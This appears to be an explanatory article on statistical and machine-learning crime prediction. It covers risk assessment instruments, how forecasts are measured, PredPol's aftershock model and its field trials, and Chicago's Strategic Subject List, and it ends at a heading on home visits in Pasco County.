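# Machine-learning crime prediction in policing, sentencing and parole: reliability and vulnerability to manipulation

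## What is machine-learning crime prediction, and who uses it?

Crime prediction is the use of statistical models to estimate where crime will occur, who will commit it, who will suffer it, or who committed an offence that police have already recorded. Police forces use the estimates to direct patrols and identify suspects. Courts consult them when setting bail and sentencing, as do prisons and parole authorities when deciding how to hold people and when to release them. Some models are checklists that an official can score by hand, while others are machine-learning programs that derive their rules from large sets of past cases. People commonly call both kinds artificial intelligence.

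The usual classification of police prediction methods comes from *Predictive Policing* (Perry, McInnis and colleagues, 2013), a reference guide for police agencies from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It sorts them into methods for predicting where and when crimes will happen, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a past crime. Because the last group doesn't predict future events, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* treats it as an investigative aid more than a forecast. Victim prediction gets less attention than the rest. One example is VioGén, a system run by Spain's interior ministry that assesses the risk of gender-based violence.

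Most programs are either place-based or person-based. Place-based programs forecast where and when crime is likely to be reported. Person-based programs, which police use much less often, forecast whether a particular person will offend or become a victim. David Weisburd, who chaired the workshop behind the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), noted that the field has no precise definition of predictive policing and that people often avoid the term even for tools that plainly fit it.

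### One case, from patrol to parole

Suppose police in an American city arrest a 23-year-old man for burglary. Predictions may have influenced the case before police identified him as a suspect. Officers may have driven past the house because software marked that block as high-risk for the evening shift. After the burglary, a detective may have run a program that looks for similar break-ins elsewhere. New York's police built one, Patternizr, to help analysts link burglaries, robberies and thefts across precincts. If the man was already on a list of likely offenders, officers may have visited him or watched him more closely than they otherwise would have.

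After an arrest, officials use a different kind of tool, called a risk assessment instrument. This is a questionnaire or formula that turns facts about a person into a score for the risk of reoffending or missing court. Before the bail hearing, court staff enter the defendant's age, charge and record, and the judge sees the result. Pretrial tools generally rely on static factors, which are facts the defendant cannot change, such as past convictions, according to *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020). If the defendant is convicted, a second instrument may estimate his risk of recidivism (reoffending, usually measured by a new arrest or conviction within a fixed period) for the sentencing judge. The prison may use another score to choose his security level, the parole board another to help decide on release, and his supervising officer another to decide how closely to monitor him.

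Few people would encounter all of these tools, and an official still makes the decision at each stage. But a patrol forecast can affect later scores, because any arrest it leads to goes into the person's criminal history, which is an input to nearly all of them.

### From records to a risk category

Developers build a model from a table of past cases. Each row is a person, or a small area in a given week. The columns hold the inputs, such as age, number of previous arrests and current charge. *Predictive Policing* (2026), from the Rutgers Policy Lab, describes the typical inputs for places as crime reports, calls for service and arrest records. Another column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as whether police arrested the person again within two years. Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so developers use arrests, convictions or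 reports as labels, and a model trained on arrests predicts arrests rather than crime itself.

Training means searching for the formula that best turns inputs into labels. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine* that a computer fits many versions of the formula to past cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. A formula can match old cases closely and still do badly on new ones, so a careful developer then validates it by testing it on people or periods not used in training.

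The model produces a probability, such as a 65% chance of a new arrest. Officials rarely use that number directly. Instead, one or more thresholds are set to convert it into a category such as "low" or "high" risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the data cannot determine whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, or whether the threshold should be lower for violent crime. Setting a threshold is a policy decision, even when a software company makes it, because it depends on how many people it is acceptable to detain needlessly in order to prevent one offence.

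People have long disputed what such a probability means for one person. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) recalls the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1942 objection that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport argued that he will or won't reoffend for reasons of his own. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same complaint in medicine by arguing that a doctor's judgment also rests on what happened to earlier patients. Both arguments are still made today. A risk score describes a group of people who share certain recorded facts, and it leaves out whatever nobody recorded about the individual.

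Machine-learning crime prediction involves less machine learning than its name suggests. Most instruments in use are fixed point scores or regressions, which are formulas that give each factor a weight and add up the results. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool, has nine factors whose weights appear to come from a regression, rounded to whole numbers so that staff can score them easily. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, a commercial instrument whose maker publishes little about how it works, suggest that it is also close to a weighted sum. For older questionnaires such as the LSI-R, common in sentencing and probation, researchers chose the form of the formula from theory and earlier studies instead of having a computer search for it.

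Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example of machine learning, in the narrower sense, in this kind of risk assessment. Pennsylvania's parole board uses a random forest, which builds many decision trees on varying samples of the data and combines their predictions. Uptake may be slow partly because there is little to gain. Complicated methods do best on images, sound and text, whereas a criminal justice file often amounts to a few facts about age, criminal record and employment.

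The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) likewise found that AI in the field consisted mainly of conventional statistics, though it expected that to change. It also adopted a federal definition under which no system is too simple to count as AI, so an agency that says it uses AI to assess risk may be using a nine-item form. The distinction matters because a model that its operators retrain on new records can change without anyone deciding that it should, while a fixed score changes only when someone revises it.

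### Measuring a forecast

Suppose a model screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom will commit a serious violent offence. That 1% is the base rate, the share of a population for whom the predicted event occurs. The model flags 80% of the future offenders and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
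| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 990 of 9,900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. An official assessing a flagged person needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the predicted outcome. Although neither error rate looks alarming, this value is only 80 of 1,070, about 7.5%, so more than nine in ten flagged people would have committed no serious violent offence.

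A person the model flags is about seven and a half times as likely to offend as the average person in the group. That might justify offering help or looking more closely at the file, but whether it could justify imprisonment is a separate question. The positive predictive value is low because offending is rare in this group. When non-offenders outnumber offenders by 99 to 1, even a small error rate among non-offenders produces more false flags than a high success rate among offenders produces correct ones. If the base rate were 30% and the two error rates stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be about 77%. A tool that predicts any new arrest tolerably well can therefore be very bad at predicting murder.

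Raising the threshold makes a flag more likely to be correct, but the tool then misses more offenders. If 100 people in a group of 10,000 will offend, a strict threshold that wrongly flags 2% of non-offenders and finds half of the offenders would flag 248 people. Of those, 50 would offend, about 20%, and the tool would miss the other 50 offenders.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, doesn't show most of this. The model in the table classifies 8,990 people correctly, or 89.9%, while a model that never flagged anyone would be correct 99% of the time.

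Researchers therefore prefer measures that do not depend on one threshold. The most common is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so halving every probability the model produces would not change it.

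Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% reoffend. A model can be well calibrated overall without distinguishing between people, for example if it gives everyone the overall reoffending rate as their score. A judge who reads "65%" on a form is relying on calibration, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies measure it.

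### Reliability and security

All of these measures concern reliability, which is whether a score means what its users think it means when the people who supply and enter the data act in good faith. A model can be unreliable because its training records were poor, because a court applies it to a different population from the one it was developed on, or because a clerk mistypes a date of birth.

Security is a separate property, which concerns whether someone can deliberately change the score. A defendant might invent a job, or an officer might record an incident under too serious a heading. Input manipulation is deliberately altering the facts of one case to change its score, and it is possible even with a paper checklist. Data poisoning is altering the training data to change what a model learns, and it works only if the model is later trained or retrained on the altered records.

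American federal policy distinguishes reliability from resistance to manipulation. An executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies' AI to be "accurate, reliable, and effective" and, separately, "safe, secure, and resilient". The distinction makes sense because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A validation study takes past records as given and measures how well the scores matched the outcomes. If nobody had tried to cheat the system when those records were made, a high AUC doesn't show what would happen once somebody did.

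The same wrong entry can be a problem of reliability or of manipulation. A missing conviction lowers a man's score whether a clerk overlooked it or a friend in the records office removed it. Accidental errors occur throughout a database, so a routine audit of sample files has a fair chance of finding them, but a person who falsifies a record can choose the field that changes the score most and a place that nobody checks.

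### From parole tables to police data platforms

The practice is older than the computer. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of some 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons to find what distinguished those who stayed out of trouble from those who did not. He chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess hoped such scoring would make parole fairer and more generous.

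Outside Illinois, parole authorities made little use of these methods until the 1970s. The instruments that spread in that decade relied almost entirely on age and criminal history. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) connects them with a wider set of policies that used criminal records to decide whom to imprison and for how long. By the 1980s, critics wanted instruments that would help lower a person's risk as well as estimate it. In 1994, Virginia became the first state to use a recidivism instrument in sentencing.

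Police forecasting developed separately, from maps of crime "hot spots". In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models, and commercial products followed. The best known, PredPol, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to forecast property crime. Departments also tried scoring individuals, but by the end of the 2010s many of those programs had stopped amid doubts about their effectiveness, bias and effect on civil rights.

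Stand-alone crime prediction products have since declined more than the use of prediction itself. PredPol's owners renamed it Geolitica, and SoundThinking, a company that began with gunshot detection, took over its clients and now sells forecasting as part of a larger package. At the National Academies workshop, retired police chief Jim Bueermann said he expected prediction to come "baked in" to the case-management software officers use every day, whether or not their department had chosen to buy a prediction tool.

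Federal agencies are expanding their own use of crime prediction. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reported in February 2026 that the Justice Department's list of AI uses had grown by 31% in a year and included work on predictive models. Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage relayed a 404 Media investigation in September 2026, which reported that the Border Patrol runs units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

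*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) found multiple systems in use across American police forces, courts and prisons, but comprehensive figures on adoption remain limited. Agencies that use these tools are also hard to count because forecasting is sometimes bundled with other software, so a department can have the feature without running a forecasting program.

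## How do programs forecast where crime will happen, and do the forecasts reduce it?

Reported crime clusters in a small part of any city. One study found that half of Seattle's reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of its blocks, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Police knew about this clustering long before they had forecasting software, and many departments already used hot-spot maps, which mark the places with the most recorded crime so that commanders can send extra patrols there. Experiments have generally found that such patrols reduce crime. To be useful, a place-based program therefore has to make accurate forecasts, officers have to act on them, and the result has to be better than the department would have achieved with an ordinary map. Few studies test all three conditions at once.

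### The aftershock model behind PredPol

PredPol's model comes from seismology. An earthquake temporarily raises the chance of further earthquakes nearby, and burglary follows a similar pattern, partly because offenders go back to areas they know. Criminologists call this pattern near-repeat victimisation. A statistical model is called self-exciting if each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events.

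Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the version they tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. They divided the map into boxes 150 metres on a side. The expected number of crimes per day in a box at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the background rate, which reflects whatever makes that box persistently risky. The sum adds a contribution from every earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of crime i. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. Each box has its own μ, but θ and ω are the same across the map.

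Suppose a box has μ = 0.02, or about seven background crimes a year, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, and its only recent burglary was three days ago. That burglary adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1 × 3), which is 0.03 × 0.741, or about 0.022 crimes a day. With the background rate, the total is about 0.042, roughly double the usual figure. Immediately after the burglary the rate was 0.05. The extra risk halves about every seven days, so after a month the rate has almost returned to 0.02. A second burglary yesterday would add another 0.027 and bring today's total to about 0.069.

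Police records do not show which crimes triggered which, so the program estimates this. It starts with a guess at the parameters. For each recorded crime, it then calculates the probability that the crime was a background event and the probability that each earlier crime triggered it. If another burglary happened in the example box today, the probability that it was a background event would be 0.02 divided by 0.042, or about 47%. The probability that the burglary three days ago triggered it would be the other 53%. The program then uses these probabilities as fractional counts to recalculate the parameters. For example, the new θ is the average number of triggered crimes per recorded crime, and the new ω is one divided by the average wait between a crime and those it triggered. The program repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

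At 4 a.m. every day in the trials, the software ranked all the boxes using the previous 365 days of records. It put the top 20 for each shift on a map, which supervisors handed out at roll call. The model used only the type, time and place of reported crimes. It used no information about residents, although crime reports depend on who calls the police and where officers already patrol.

Even in a high-ranking box, a crime is unlikely on any given shift. At 0.042 crimes a day, the example box has about a 2% chance of a crime during a 12-hour shift. The forecast may still be useful for choosing between boxes.

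### Models built from surroundings and event sequences

Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, forecasts crime from the physical environment. An analyst maps features associated with a type of crime, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant properties, and looks for places where several coincide. The method can identify a dangerous place before anyone reports a crime there, whereas PredPol's model can rank a box highly only after crimes have occurred in it. Risk terrain modelling can also suggest why a place is dangerous. In Newark, New Jersey, the analysis linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) describes how a housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on, while community groups turned other lots into well-lit green space.

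Some programs combine these approaches. HunchLab, sold by the Philadelphia company Azavea, used past crime, near-repeat patterns, land use, census data and the time of day or year. It fitted hundreds of decision trees, each trained to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

In *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias in US cities* (2022), Rotaru and colleagues divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet across and had a model learn how events in one tile changed the chance of later events in others. The model had an average AUC of about 0.9 for forecasts a week ahead. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, not the share of predicted crimes that happened. The test used historical records, so it could not show what would happen if police patrolled the predicted tiles.

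### How accurate are the forecasts?

Patrols can prevent the crime a forecast predicts, which makes an accurate forecast look wrong. Mohler and colleagues therefore ran silent tests, in which they compared forecasts with crime reports without sending officers to the predicted boxes. They tested the model against human crime analysts, using 20 boxes per shift from each. In two Kent divisions, Maidstone and Sevenoaks, officers received neither set of boxes. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers received one set each day, so the researchers scored each method only on days when officers had the other method's boxes.

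The table gives the percentage of target crimes, mostly burglary and vehicle crime, that fell inside the chosen boxes. It also includes simple maps that ranked boxes by the number of crimes in the previous three or seven days.

| Method | Maidstone | Sevenoaks | Southwest Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exciting model | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Crime analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Map of the past 7 days | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
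| Map of the past 3 days | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Random boxes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The model captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, and far more than chance would. These results are respectable, since the boxes covered only about 0.1% of the land in each Kent division and 1.3% in Southwest. Still, at least nine in ten crimes happened outside the model's boxes.

The researchers had a stake in the outcome. Mohler and another author co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its board of advisers. The remaining two worked for the police forces that took part. These ties make independent tests more important, but they are no reason to discard a randomised experiment.

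The best-known independent check was much less favorable to the company. The Markup obtained 23,760 predictions that the software, later renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. After removing 129 that coincided with a police visit, the reporters compared the remaining 23,631 with crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a report of the predicted type of crime in the predicted place and shift, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

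The low success rate reflects the number of predictions as well as the quality of the model. The software issued 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded 336 crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months, or slightly more than one a day. Even if every crime had matched a separate prediction, only about 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct.

A fairer measure is the share of crimes the boxes captured, which was 34 of 336, or about 10%. That is similar to the best result in Kent, although the two tests used different areas and numbers of boxes. The Markup judged this slightly better than choosing places at random, but it did not run the same test on random boxes or a hot-spot map, so the Plainfield results don't show how much the model added. The test also counted only reported crime, and many victims never call the police.

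The predictions were still of little use to an officer because each one covered a shift of more than 11 hours. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who has written a book on data-driven policing, told The Markup that the timing was flawed because the software was supposed to put officers in the right place at the right time.

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built its own model to estimate the probability of at least one property crime in each 400-foot cell over the next month. The inputs included recent crime, disorder calls, juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole. Maps marked cells red if the estimated probability was at least 60%. RAND reported in its 2014 evaluation that when the department tested the model on the second half of 2011, only 25% of red cells had a crime in a given month. The model was poorly calibrated, but the red and orange cells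 together contained 48% of the property crimes, so a commander could reasonably use such a map to rank places, though not to estimate the chance of a crime.

### Do patrols follow them?

Plainfield's police hardly used the forecasts. The department paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension, but officials said that even the 129 recorded visits were coincidences. Captain David Guarino told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Geolitica's website carried a testimonial from a former Plainfield sergeant, who said that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and described a robbery ten feet from a box. Guarino did not know of the robbery. The Markup asked 37 other departments whether a prediction had led directly to an arrest, and none could name a case.

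In Los Angeles, officers visited the boxes when they had no calls to answer, stayed about 20 minutes at a time, and spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box. Shreveport's officers started energetically, but their monthly hours fell by more than 60% over the trial. Commanders there also never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics.

Assigning a car to the predicted areas does not ensure that it stays there. During a trial in Philadelphia, researchers rode with officers whose main job was to patrol these areas. The share of cars in the areas was 50% or higher for less than half of an eight-hour shift. Officers left to back up colleagues, process arrests or take breaks, and one-way streets made it impractical to stay inside a single block. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, therefore also counted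 crimes in the neighbouring cells.

If crime does not fall when police use forecasting software, the forecasts may have been wrong, officers may not have gone to the predicted locations, or they may have gone and done nothing useful. A study that records only which software was used and the crime rate cannot show which of these happened.

### Does crime fall in the predicted places?

The most widely cited evidence that the forecasts reduce crime comes from Los Angeles. On each of 510 trial days across three police divisions, Mohler and colleagues randomly chose whether officers would receive a map with the model's boxes or an analyst's. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds.

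The study's main result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, compares patrols on model days with an estimate of crime if nobody patrolled the boxes, not with analyst days. The researchers fitted a line relating the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On model days, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week than the estimated 58 with no patrol. The researchers' projected saving of $17 million a year for the city uses the same comparison.

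On analyst days the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two effects is smaller than its standard error, so the trial does not establish that patrols based on the model prevented more crime than those based on the analysts' maps.

Another weakness is that the researchers randomised the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they would have less of it on days with a lot of crime. Crime could therefore be lower on days with more patrol even if the patrols deterred nobody.

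The raw crime counts differed little between model days and analyst days. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on 62 model days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day on model days and 8.9 on analyst days. A real improvement of a few percent might be hard to detect in a trial this short, but the evidence for one is much weaker than the headline result suggests.

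In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues compared ways for police to use crime forecasts. They randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups. Officers in the first group were told about the predicted areas at roll call, the second group sent a marked car to patrol them, the third sent an unmarked car, and the fourth policed as usual. The HunchLab software selected three 500-foot boxes per district for an eight-hour shift. The experiment covered property crime for about three months in the summer of 2015, then violent crime for another three after the districts were randomly reassigned.

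Property crime was 31% lower in districts with marked cars than in the control districts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the plausible range ran from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. In the eight hours after the patrols ended, property crime was about 40% less likely, but this was not significant either. Telling officers about the boxes or sending unmarked cars made no clear difference. Estimates of violent crime were higher in the marked-car districts and in those where officers were told about the boxes than in the control districts, but none of these differences was significant.

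Crime was too rare for a precise answer. The five control districts recorded 68 property crimes in their predicted areas and the neighbouring cells during the whole summer phase. The researchers had also put the software at a disadvantage by requiring three boxes even in quiet districts and adding some random variation, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same blocks was boring.

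Ratcliffe and colleagues regard the 31% as modest evidence that visible patrol works, but CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, an assessment from the US Justice Department's program database, concludes that the experiment did not have its intended effects on crime. It also describes the increase in violent crime in the awareness districts as statistically significant, but the original paper reports p = 0.15. The more cautious reading is that the experiment could neither demonstrate a benefit nor rule out a substantial one.

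The clearest sign of a crime reduction comes from *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), which examined an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people where PredPol selected 24 boxes per district and shift. On 20 November 2019 the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept generating the old set in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar boxes that they would have received without the change.

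Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 delivered boxes, from an average of 9.3. That is a reduction of nearly 30%, but with 24 boxes per shift, it means only roughly one fewer crime in each district every 14 shifts. Jabri found no sign that crime had moved to neighboring areas, and the total still fell by 19% when she included the eight surrounding boxes.

The department did not track its cars, so Jabri could not observe how long officers spent in the boxes. She inferred their presence partly from an increase in reports of gunfire, since officers nearby might hear the shots or residents might be more willing to report them. The comparison is also valid only if nothing else affecting crime in those particular boxes changed in November 2019. She controlled for past crime and district trends, and she also found a reduction when she separately compared boxes just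 above and below the estimated selection threshold.

Extra patrols also had drawbacks. There was suggestive evidence that traffic incidents increased, and the effect on traffic arrests was disproportionately larger for Black people than for white people. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but did not fall proportionally among Black people. Such arrests also enter the records used to train other models. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that bad things can happen when police are sent to a place, even if no crime occurs there.

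### Do forecasts beat an ordinary hot-spot map?

Neither the Philadelphia study nor Jabri's shows whether forecasts improve on an officer's own choice of where to patrol, because both compared patrols in predicted areas with places that did not get those patrols. A marked car might have done as much good on a block that an experienced sergeant picked from last year's crime map.

For 29 weeks in 2012, three police districts in Shreveport received maps of crime forecasts from a statistical model, while three similar districts used conventional hot-spot maps. Both groups had overtime money for operations against property crime. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with the forecasts.

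With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. In the two forecast districts under one command, property crime fell by 35% relative to the control districts in the first four months. Officers there worked in pairs, did not answer routine calls, and questioned neighbours after a burglary. The third forecast district, under another command, used single-officer cars that also answered calls, and its crime rate did not change significantly. The improvement disappeared as the first command reduced its hours. RAND could not establish what caused the improvement, but the map alone is an unlikely explanation because both commands had the same kind.

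PredPol's formula suggests why its advantage over an ordinary map may be small. The formula adds a short-term effect of recent crimes, scaled by θ, to a background rate. If θ is zero, the model is a hot-spot map based on a year of crime reports. In Southwest Los Angeles, 97% of the model's boxes were the same the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later, so the forecasts changed much less than the phrase "near real-time" implies. Shreveport's hot spots were also stable enough that the department decided to run its model only once a month.

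The silent tests in Los Angeles and Kent did not include a map of the whole previous year. The three-day and seven-day maps were weaker comparisons because each box has so little crime that a few days of data contain a lot of chance variation. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which statistical models outperformed standard hot-spot methods, so the model's short-term component may well improve the forecasts, but their field trial does not show by how much.

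Officers have often said that they already knew what the software predicted. Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. When the department raised concerns, the company warned that the software might not work very well in places with little crime. Rio Rancho, New Mexico, reached much the same conclusion.

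Risk terrain modelling has a somewhat better record. The R Street Institute cites evaluations in Newark, Chicago, Kansas City, Colorado Springs and Glendale, Arizona, that found less crime after agencies targeted the places the method identified. Those agencies tailored their responses to the conditions in each place, so the evaluations measured the combined effect of the forecast and the response. Shreveport's analysts had tried the method and rejected it because it produced large hot spots that officers already knew about. That is a drawback if the forecasts are meant to give officers new information, but much less of one if they are meant to persuade a city to repair a vacant lot.

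Rigorous tests of these forecasts are rare. A 2024 systematic review of place-based prediction screened 161 studies and found only six that met its strictest standard, according to the R Street Institute. To qualify, a study had to randomise, test the forecasts in the field and account for crime moving elsewhere. Simple before-and-after comparisons are much more common. Atlanta reported that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones that tried PredPol in 2013, while it rose in zones without the software. The city then expanded the program to all zones. Without random assignment, these figures cannot separate the software's effect from other differences between the zones.

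### What happened to the programs

Los Angeles, where PredPol began, dropped it in 2020 after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing the same year. Plainfield and Elgin also stopped using the software.

The Dutch police took place-based prediction further than most, building their own Crime Anticipation System (CAS) and beginning to extend it nationwide in 2017. CAS scores map squares 125 metres on a side. It combined crime records with information about each area, so it was closer to HunchLab than to PredPol's simple formula. Evaluators of the Dutch pilots had not been able to show that it reduced crime.

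In the United States, SoundThinking took over Geolitica's customers but did not keep the PredPol model. It hired Geolitica's engineers before Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023, but a senior vice president told The Markup that SoundThinking had not bought any of the crime prediction code. SoundThinking already had its own forecasting product because it had acquired HunchLab in 2018.

In 2026 place-based forecasting survives mainly as part of these larger packages, and a police department that buys one may not use predictions to direct its patrols. In 2022 Geolitica offered San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. San Ramon chose the cheapest, which let the department track its patrols and choose its own locations.

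## How do police use predictions about individuals in patrol and investigation?

A person-based prediction gives officers a name or a number plate, so they can act on it at once by knocking on a door or stopping a car, whereas a place-based forecast sends them to a street where they may find nobody. Officers often see very little of the reasoning behind a person-based prediction. They may get a score on a dashboard or a message in a group chat, while the explanation stays with an analyst or a software supplier.

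### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police began scoring people for their risk of gun violence in 2012, using models built at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The first version used only two inputs to predict who would become a homicide victim. One was the number of people arrested alongside the subject who later became homicide victims. The other was the number of victims who had been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees. The model covered five years of arrests and gave recent ones more weight. Its risk estimate rose faster with each additional link, reaching thousands of times the general public's risk for some people with many links. The developers attributed this partly to the shape of the fitted curve and capped the figure at "500+".

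The police department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone at the cap. Its operations centre then changed the selection using its own intelligence, so the 426 people on the March 2013 list were not simply the model's 426 highest scorers. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation for the RAND Corporation, found that district commanders received the names with almost no guidance. In seven of the 22 districts, commanders sent officers to contact listed people, usually at home. In ten, they asked officers to approach listed people if they noticed them, and in the other five they did some of both. Nobody mentioned the list at more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers watched. According to slides published by the National Academies, the spreadsheet never changed during the evaluation year.

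Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and three of the victims were on the list. People on the list faced unusual danger, since 0.7% of them died by homicide, about twice the rate among other arrestees with a link to a past victim. But adding all 17,754 of those other arrestees to the list would have brought the number of victims on it to only 67. Most of the 405 victims had an arrest record but no such link.

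Homicides fell by about four a month after the list appeared. When Saunders and colleagues reran the analysis with false start dates in each of the six previous months, they found slightly larger falls, so the decline had begun before the list. They also found that listed people had more contact with police than similar arrestees who were not listed, and were no less likely to be shot or killed. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure is based on nine arrests, against five in the matched group. Police attributed the difference to officers searching the list for suspects after a shooting, although the model had been built to find likely victims.

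The Chicago Police Department (2016) replied that the evaluation was out of date and that version 5, which was already in use, was more than three times as accurate. Its developers said that 29% of the top 400 people became involved in gun violence within 18 months. But the city's inspector general later found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

These later versions produced the score that made the list notorious. The Chicago Police Department's *Strategic Subject List*, a public dataset of arrests from 2012 to 2016, describes a scale from 0 (extremely low risk) to 500 (extremely high risk) of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Version 5 had eight inputs:

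- times the person had been shot
- times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- age at latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- arrests for violence
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- drug arrests
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

These inputs did not fully determine the score. View from the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* relays reporting by the South Side Weekly on a young man who was one of 153 people to score 500, though he had never been arrested for violence or gun possession. A second step had adjusted his score for his associates' records. Upturn (2017), a technology policy group, pointed out that the final score also didn't distinguish a likely gunman from a likely victim. Police said they would pay closer attention to anyone who scored 250 or above.

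### What the inspector general found

The Chicago Police Department had given risk scores to 399,412 people by July 2018. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that the department scored everyone arrested in a four-year period, even if their only arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour. Gunshot victims with no arrest received no score because they had no identification number in the system, although they were among the people the model was supposed to protect.

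The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, when it replaced them with risk tiers from a sixth version. During that time, people who stayed out of trouble kept their old scores, and anyone first arrested in 2017 had no score. Some records lacked an age, although age strongly affected the result. Others showed criminal activity after the person's death, or more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected a small share of people. The inspector general called the scores unreliable, meaning unfit to act on, but did not validate them statistically.

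Any sworn officer could look up a score, whether or not the job required it, and nobody monitored who did. The county sheriff had access under a signed agreement, prosecutors sometimes received scores with case records, and briefings to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether a shooting victim had a score. Senior staff nevertheless told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. From March 2015 officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, so every agency that could read those reports could also see the scores.

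Few of these readers knew what the scores meant. One district commander guessed that 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but in the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed members. Several commanders believed the scores were used only to refer people to a program of warnings and social services. But department orders also allowed the scores to be used to choose people for tougher prosecution, and a person who had received one of the warnings could face harsher charges after a later arrest. The score might be based on arrests that never led to a conviction.

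The department shut the program down on 1 November 2019, after it had received $3.8 million in federal grants. The department had never obtained the algorithm from the university, so it could not have continued the program alone.

### Home visits in Pasco County

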